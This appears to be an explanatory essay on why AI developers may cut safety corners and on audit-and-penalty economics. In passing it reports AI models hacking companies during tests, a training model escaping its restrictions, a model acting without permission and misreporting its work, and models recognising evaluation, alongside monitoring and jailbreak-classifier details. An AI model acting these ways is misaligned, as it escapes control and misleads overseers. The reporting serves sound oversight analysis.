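# Why AI developers may gain from cutting corners, and what makes compliance pay when not everything can be monitored

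## What counts as cutting corners, and why can outsiders not see all of it?

AI developers are companies that train and sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have obligations to customers under contracts, to governments under laws, and to the public under safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A developer cuts corners when it saves compute (processing time on specialised chips), time or effort by doing less than a rule, contract or public promise requires. Much of the theory comes from economists, who have long studied similar conduct among insured drivers, contractors and employees.

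The most obvious saving is in compute. Business customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send a request and get text back. They pick a model by name and pay that model's price. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could bill for the advertised model while a cheaper one writes the answers. The substitute might be a smaller model, or the same model with its internal numbers stored less precisely. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting the practice, considers a provider that sends only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, so that no single answer reveals the swap. This is an opportunity researchers have described, not a case of a provider being caught.

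Skipping safety measures can also reduce latency, the delay before an answer arrives. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says that one small safety filter adds about half a second to each request. In September 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began testing a model router, a system that could move a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a better-suited model, often a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, presented this as a safety measure in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers on its $5 plan, and sent all their requests to GPT-5.2 Instant, its fastest and most cost-effective model. The reasoning models' slow answers had reduced daily use.

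A developer can also save time by shortening a check. OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4. For o3, in April 2025, testers had days, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Short tests can miss dangers that take longer to find. Sources quoted by TechBriefly (2025) recalled that GPT-4's testers found concerning capabilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had a good balance of speed and thoroughness.

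Each case involves moral hazard, the problem that arises when one party's effort affects another party who cannot observe it. The API customer gets worse answers, the distressed ChatGPT user may get a less careful reply, and the public is exposed to any problems the o3 testers had no time to find. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that buyers will pay more for a safer product only if they can see how safe it is. Otherwise the company cannot recover what it spends on safety through higher prices, so it has a reason to spend too little. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians, and better information for buyers does not protect these people. Askell and colleagues assume, as a kind of worst case, that companies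 seek only profit, but say they do not believe this of real companies.

An example with invented figures shows where this can lead. Suppose a million tokens (word fragments, the units providers charge for) from a large model are worth $12 to a customer and cost $6 to produce, while a million from a small model are worth $5 and cost $2. The customer can pay $9, a fair price for the large model, or $4, a fair price for the small one. The table shows what each side gains.

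| | Provider serves the large model | Provider serves the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays $9 | customer +$3, provider +$3 | customer −$4, provider +$7 |
| Customer pays $4 | customer +$8, provider −$2 | customer +$1, provider +$2 |

The provider earns more with the small model whatever the customer pays, so a customer who understands this pays $4. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. The provider would lose money by serving the large model at $4, and a customer who offered $9 would still get the small one. Both would do better if the customer paid $9 and the provider served the large model as promised, but the $9 contract is not incentive compatible, meaning that keeping it is not the provider's most profitable choice. Keeping it would become the most profitable choice if substituting the small model cost the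 provider more than the $4 it brings in.

### Breach, error and disagreement

Incentives of this kind influence choices, but some shortfalls are unintended. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate them. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

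Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at Anthropic chose this to save money. But a company chooses how hard to look for its own faults, and outsiders can see that effort no better than they can see which model wrote an answer. Moral hazard therefore extends to errors, because they depend on how much care the company takes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) was troubled less by the mistake than by how long such mistakes last and how widely they spread. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

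Honest disagreement about what a rule requires is harder to sort out. OpenAI defended ending the routing by citing its own research, in which GPT-5.2 Instant scored about as well as the reasoning models or better on most safety benchmarks, including those for mental health. If the benchmarks measure what matters, the router was by then adding delay without benefit, and OpenAI cut no corner by removing it. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to conversations with people in distress will disagree. The disagreement is harder to settle because the evidence came from the company that gained from the change.

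Anthropic's thresholds raise the same difficulty. Its trigger for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Zvi finds the new wording reasonable as a main scenario, but argues that a developer should honour a threshold even when it thinks a particular crossing should not count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. That seems right, at least when a developer rewrites a threshold while one of its models is close to it, because outsiders could not then tell a good-faith revision from evasion.

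Openly dropping a promise is different from secretly breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety framework the commitment to pause training or delay a release if a model's capabilities outran its safety measures. Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* reports that the company gave competition and the lack of regulation as its reasons. Readers may reasonably think the new policy is worse, but customers and governments could at least read it and respond.

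Without such openness, outsiders have to guess. When OpenAI introduced safety routing in 2025, paying users accused it of secretly moving them to inferior models (TechRadar, *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). The switch was real, but users could not see the reason for it. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results, so readers could not tell whether a particular test had been skipped or just not published.

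### Why monitoring is partial

Models produce so much text that people can read only a small fraction of it. To learn whether contractors had misused the unfiltered models, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message they had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So people read 92 transcripts from eleven months of traffic and relied on the screening model for the rest. Anthropic's routine checks on its own staff's use of AI agents are also incomplete. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that they now extend to "most" other internal uses. Even these partial checks depend on access to the company's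 own records, whereas a customer sees only its own requests.

Developers keep the rest of the evidence secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that much of this secrecy is legitimate, since details of a model's construction and defences are valuable to rivals and thieves. But published material rarely shows under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who admit outside assessors usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even employees may not see all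 the evidence. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so closed off from one another that it was hard to know what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

Checking from outside is also difficult because a model's output varies. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time, and honest providers run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* deals with this by measuring how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, compared with that model's typical responses. Across 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A positive result is therefore enough to justify a closer look,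 but a customer who cancelled a contract over one would sometimes wrong an honest provider. Brundage and colleagues warn that a clean result can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the model or the software around it changes.

Some outside evaluators said in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation. Tests have also become expensive, partly because bigger ones use more compute and partly because the old ones have become too easy for current models. If every model scores 95% on a test of hacking skill, the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

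Such a test is hard to replace. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Some models have also learned to recognise when someone is evaluating them, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

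More money would pay for compute and harder tests, but it would not by itself give evaluators more time or access, because companies let them in voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because testers depend on the companies, they "have to stay on their good side", and said this is why testing windows are short and access is limited. If Chan is right, training more evaluators will relieve only part of the shortage.

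Finally, much of what outsiders would want to check happens before a product exists. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems. A week later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during safety testing. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found three hacks by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. Zvi points out that the company had noticed none of them until the events at OpenAI prompted the review.

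A rule that takes effect only at release would miss models that are never released and any harm done before release. Anthropic's August report mentions a model, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than the company's strongest released model at the time. Model 2 has not gone through the full set of pre-release tests because Anthropic has no plans to release it. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that recent events have made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad aims would do its damage during training or internal testing.

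### Deterrence without full sight

Developers may still comply when outsiders see only part of what they do. A developer tempted to cut a corner has to weigh the saving against the expected loss, which depends on both the size of the loss and the chance of being caught. A large loss makes up for a small chance of being caught, within limits that a short formula can express. The provider in the example above gains $4 per million tokens by substituting, but it may risk losing far more than that if a customer tests a small share of the answers and would close a large account on finding a swap.

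Anthropic's handling of its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 suggests how quickly the prospect of a loss can change a developer's behavior. The company planned to lower the quality of its answers to requests that seemed aimed at building advanced language models, without telling the user. Outsiders learned of the plan from page 13 of the document Anthropic published with the model. The reaction was so fierce that by the following evening Anthropic had promised to move such users openly to a weaker model instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The critics didn't need to catch a degraded answer, but they knew of the plan only because Anthropic had disclosed it. A developer that kept quiet would have faced no such reaction until someone found out.

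Even full visibility does little to deter a developer that has little to lose. Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause. The framework was voluntary, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to keep such a commitment on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

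## What does a developer gain by skipping checks, and have developers done it?

How much a developer saves by dropping a safeguard depends on how much compute it uses, and some safeguards now use far less than they did. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get dangerous help that a model would normally refuse. The defence used two classifiers, smaller models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the main model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

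A year later, researchers at the company wrote that these drawbacks had limited the system's practical use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced them by giving most conversations only a check that takes very little compute. A simple detector reuses calculations that the main model has already made while writing, and only exchanges that look suspicious go on to a stronger classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1%. The paper also reports a fortyfold saving, but that compares the new system with a prototype that used more compute, not with the 2025 filters. The new system flags just 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It is also harder to beat, so Anthropic did not have to accept a weaker filter to save compute. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, testers found no single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all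 eight target questions.

Other safeguards still require substantial compute. In August 2026 OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its most capable models while it trains and tests them with tools, such as the ability to run code. A detector inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models in the workloads it covers, though the figure varies considerably between workloads.

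Checking an answer before anyone can act on it also takes time. A developer can avoid the wait by reviewing the records afterwards, but by then it is too late to stop anything. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitored its own employees' use of its coding models this way, and accepted that this was not adequate protection against a model that caused harm inside the company.

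To see what these percentages could mean in money, suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on inference and expects a new model to add $5 billion a year in revenue. Both figures are invented.

| What the developer drops | What it gains |
|---|---|
| A filter that adds 23.7% to all inference, for a year | about $1.2 billion |
| A monitor that adds 20% to all inference, for a year | $1 billion |
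| A filter that adds 1% to all inference, for a year | $50 million |
| One week of testing before release | up to $96 million in revenue |
| Six weeks of testing before release | up to $577 million in revenue |

The gain from dropping a filter could be larger than the table shows if chips are scarce, because the developer could sell the freed compute for more than it cost. The testing figures are upper limits. A week's delay loses a full week's revenue only if the developer can't make up those sales later, for example because customers sign with a rival or a successor will replace the model on a fixed date. Otherwise most of the revenue is only delayed. The figures also don't subtract the cost of serving the new model, so the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue.

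Even so, this developer may gain almost twice as much by skipping one week of testing as by dropping the 1% filter for a year. Better engineering has left little to gain from dropping the filter. It has reduced the gain from skipping testing less, because some dangers take weeks to find however cheap compute is.

Anthropic faced this choice in February 2025. Its safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. The company was about to release the model, rivals were preparing their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for nearly a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that Amodei called the decision painful. Anthropic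 had a written policy for such cases, and the tests were short.

People who have worked on such launches disagree about whether developers usually take enough time. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its major launches. After resigning in 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. In a statement carried by The Standard, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both descriptions could be true of different launches.

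### Broken and reinterpreted promises

Outsiders can rarely tell when a developer has skipped a test, so the documented cases are those where a company had published a promise and someone checked a release against it. They are a poor guide to how often developers cut corners elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and argues for stricter rules.

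Google and xAI have come closest to plainly breaking their promises. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and limitations. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrast this with promises Google made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the White House, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the state of the art. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

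The promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline, so Google could call the report late rather than missing. But a safety report is of little use to people who must decide whether to rely on a model before the report comes out. If Google ran the tests, as it said, it saved no testing time and cut corners on disclosure instead. The company also did not answer when asked whether British or US government evaluators had examined the model. OpenAI had also been late, publishing the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

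According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, xAI published a safety framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. Unless the framework already exempted coding models, xAI broke its own rule, even if it later explained why the rule was a bad fit.

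OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of a promise in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI promises there not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company was not certain the model deserved the label, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

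The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so The Midas Project was also alleging that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers these safeguards only if the model can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the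 state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's own system card supports much of the Midas Project's factual case. In it, the company says the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a High model requires the safeguards. It also says it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. But the card describes many precautions against criminals misusing the model. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, screened conversations, and made frequent users of its riskier functions verify their identity. The dispute is therefore over one group of safeguards, mainly for use inside the company.

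OpenAI may well have always intended its current reading of the rule. But it published that reading together with the model that benefited from it, and the reading depends on an ability the company could not measure well. Clarifying the rule before the release, as The Midas Project suggested, would have taken little effort and removed most of the suspicion.

The phrase "sufficiently minimised" is even more open to interpretation. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's filters and found six jailbreaks that worked on every test example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that it could launch despite these results because it had other safeguards and could still detect and ban attackers. That may be right, but the framework sets no number of jailbreaks at which outsiders could say OpenAI had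 broken its promise.

Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems, which scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the product was safe to launch.

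A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The timing fits, but developers can also raise a model's scores by letting it reason for longer, so the jump in scores does not prove that Deep Think used a new model. Google's promise was about performance, so the update seems to require a new evaluation whichever model was running. Google may have kept its word if it did the further evaluations, but the only evidence the public had was a sentence from a spokesperson.

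### Rewriting the promise

A company can avoid all of these disputes by changing the promise first. Competition was only one reason Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

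This serious argument applies to any rule whose trigger the company measures for itself. An employee who concludes that a model has crossed the line may set off a delay that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while finding the tests inconclusive delays nothing. The harsher the consequence, the stronger the temptation to find the tests inconclusive. Dropping the consequence or having someone else do the measuring would remove that temptation. Anthropic's new policy removes the pressure on its evaluators, but it also removes much of the reason for running the evaluations.

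Gallagher is more troubled by a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and published this framework to comply with it shortly before the law took effect. By Gallagher's account, the framework defines levels of risk but sets no binding safeguards for them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it requires so little.

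Like Anthropic, OpenAI has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the Californian law and the EU's AI Act, and is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The reason for the separation can be innocent, because a company that risks a penalty for every ambitious promise it publishes may prefer to keep its ambitions in a document without legal force. The public may also learn more from the two documents than from one cautious text. Still, penalising companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves gives them an incentive to promise less.

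Monitoring would not help with this kind of corner-cutting, because there is no violation to detect. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that even a company founded for safety would discard its safety commitments once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of compute would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic's change fits this prediction, though it does not show that investors asked for the change.

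### What the scorecards measure

A broader survey suggests that these are not isolated cases. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies in summer 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. This finding is the easiest part of the review for others to check, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy.

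The grades are harder to interpret. Reviewers worked mostly from public policies, research and press reports, along with a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. Three of those four received failing grades. Careless companies may prefer not to answer, or careful companies that disclose little may get low marks. A developer that publishes a good policy but skips a test could outscore one that runs the test and doesn't report it. Several of the reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

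An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024, before any of the releases discussed above. The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, limited their commitments to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a developer just behind the leaders could release one model after another without having to report on any of them. A high compliance score can therefore mean either that a company did a great deal or that it had promised little.

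### When developers slowed down

Developers do not always put saving time first. Several times in 2026, they voluntarily stopped expensive work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

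In September an OpenAI model in training found a way past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that its teams should pause a serious case within 30 minutes if they could not dismiss it as a false alarm. If that rule covered this alert, staff took far longer than it allowed. The company then halted training and testing of its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

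Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in tests of whether it follows human intentions. It sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and gave false accounts of what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and that its requirements slow releases.

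These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will make large sacrifices in some circumstances, but weaker evidence about what it does when nobody is likely to notice. The August measures followed an intrusion that the victim had detected. Customers would have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, since a business does not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest. Most customers would never notice a skipped test for biological weapons risk. The September halt is harder to explain by fear of exposure, since OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem and the company announced it five days later. By then, though, the July intrusion had made another concealed failure very risky.

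Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident prompted the company's delay in November. He announced that it would start pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, in January instead of November. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that responsible practices help it to recruit. To the extent that they do, the company regains part of what it gives up by being cautious.

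Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the delay's effect on safety and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both claims can be true, because a company can lose valuable time against its rivals while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive.

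Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after the company listed on the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors therefore did not obviously treat the delay as a loss, but the price is a poor guide because index funds had to buy the shares that same day, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The post also asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough to proceed.

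Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about the earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic's claim can be partly checked against the document it filed in October before selling shares, in which it had already listed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model among its risks. A company that misleads investors in such a filing exposes itself to legal action, so Tech Trenches believes that some delay took place.

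## How likely must detection be, and how large the penalty?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of how people weigh a saving against an expected loss. *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted as Becker (1974), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In this model, offenders have ordinary motives but differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

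Let G be what a developer gains by cutting a corner and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone finds and proves the violation. F is the fine, and L is everything else the developer loses when caught, such as customers and contracts. The gain is certain, while the loss of F + L comes only with probability p. Complying is therefore at least as profitable as cutting the corner when

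G ≤ p(F + L)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. The hypothetical developer could save $50 million a year by dropping a filter that adds 1% to its compute. In this example, being caught would also cost it $200 million in lost business.

| Detection probability | Total loss needed to deter | Fine needed on top of $200m in lost business |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $800 million |
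| 10% | $500 million | $300 million |
| 25% | $200 million | none |
| 50% | $100 million | none |

The table uses one probability for both losses, which is a simplification. Customers may leave over a credible news story, while a fine requires proof, so a developer may be more likely to lose L than to pay F.

Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker points out that a government could therefore save money by inspecting less and raising the fine in proportion. If offenders care only about their average gain, halving p and doubling the loss changes nothing for them, so the cheapest policy is an enormous fine that almost nobody pays. But offenders may also care about risk. Judges commonly believe that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence, though in Becker's model this is true only of people who like taking risks. Courts may also hesitate to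 convict when the punishment is very severe, in which case raising F lowers p.

### When the regulator chooses too

Becker's condition treats the probability of detection, p, as fixed. But how often a regulator audits depends on how many violations it expects to find. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) calls ignoring this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe assumed he was alone on his island. An inspection game instead models both sides' choices, with one party deciding whether to comply and the other deciding whether to pay for an inspection.

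Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million (c) and an audit costs the regulator $1 million (k). An audit detects a skipped test half the time (d = 0.5), and a developer that is caught pays a $100 million fine (F) but loses nothing else. The regulator values each violation it catches at $20 million (R), which might represent harm prevented or credit earned. The table shows what each side gains on average, compared with the case where the developer runs the test and the regulator does not audit.

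| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips the test | developer −$40m, regulator +$9m | developer +$10m, regulator 0 |
| Developer runs the test | developer 0, regulator −$1m | developer 0, regulator 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If the regulator always audits, the developer runs the test. The audits then find nothing, so the regulator saves $1 million by stopping. Once it stops, the developer skips the test, and the regulator has a reason to start again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

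The audit rate must make skipping the test exactly as profitable as running it. Skipping saves c and costs, on average, the audit rate times dF, so the audit rate must be c/(dF), or 10/(0.5 × 100) = 20%. The violation rate must make an audit exactly worth its cost. An audit costs k and brings in, on average, the violation rate times dR, so the violation rate must be k/(dR), or 1/(0.5 × 20) = 10%. With many developers, this can mean that one in ten skips the test.

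If the fine doubles to $200 million, the audit rate halves to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 10% because its formula does not include F. This is the paradox of penalties. The higher fine may at first lead some developers to run the test. But the regulator then catches fewer violators per dollar spent on audits, so it audits less, until skipping the test is as attractive as before. The government saves $100,000 per developer in audit costs, but safety does not improve.

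Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, finds the same for rewards. In the example, a subsidy that halved the cost of the test would also halve the audit rate, and one developer in ten would still skip the test. The violation rate depends only on the regulator's payoffs, so Tsebelis recommends changing what the enforcers gain and lose. If audits cost $500,000 instead of $1 million, violations fall to 5%. A perfect audit, with d = 1, also reduces violations to 5% and halves the audit rate. In this model, spending money on more accurate audits reduces violations, but raising the fine does not.

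### How far to believe the paradox

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, reply that the result holds only if both sides choose at the same time and from a short list of options, and the change in the penalty is small enough. In the example, raising the fine from $15 million to $100 million is a large enough change to cut violations from 100% to 10%. With a fine of $15 million, even a developer that was audited every time would pay only $7.5 million on average to save $10 million, so every developer would skip the test. Once the fine is above $20 million, raising it further does not reduce violations.

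In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) responds with two more models, one in which the parties are unsure of each other's payoffs and one in which they have more options. Both give the original result. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues that this result is misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Payoffs are linked, for example, if a regulator keeps the fines it collects. A higher F then also raises R, so violations fall.

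In a laboratory experiment, people's behavior fell between the predictions of Becker and Tsebelis. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports the experiment, in which 196 people in Leipzig played an inspection game for money over 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect one person and earned 10 for catching a thief. Caught thieves lost 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In the mixed equilibrium, people steal half the time whatever the penalty, while the inspection rate falls from 83% to 20% as the penalty rises from 6 to 25 points.

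Inspections fell, but by much less than that. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, inspectors typically checked about half the time under the low penalty and about a third under the high one. Theft also fell, from around 60% to around 40%. The pattern was the same in sessions that ran in the opposite order. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter because people are not fully strategic. A simulation in which chance made up about half of each decision matched the results well.

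The strict version of the paradox therefore looks like a special case. But the inspectors did inspect less when penalties rose, though by less than the theory predicts, and a government that raises fines for AI developers should expect some decline in inspection too. It is hard to guess whether the effect would be larger or smaller than in Leipzig. A regulator and a handful of large companies with legal departments may calculate more carefully than students do, but they also deal with each other for years and under public scrutiny.

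### Promising to audit

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note that the paradox fails when the policy-maker moves first. A regulator can do this by fixing its audit rate in advance, provided developers believe it. Suppose it commits to auditing 21% of developers every year, whatever it finds. Skipping the test now costs a developer 0.21 × 0.5 × $100 million = $10.5 million on average and saves $10 million, so every developer runs the test. The regulator was already auditing 20% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so committing to one more percentage point, at an extra $10,000 per developer, cuts violations from 10% to zero. The size of the fine also matters again. If it were $200 million, a commitment to audit 11% would be enough.

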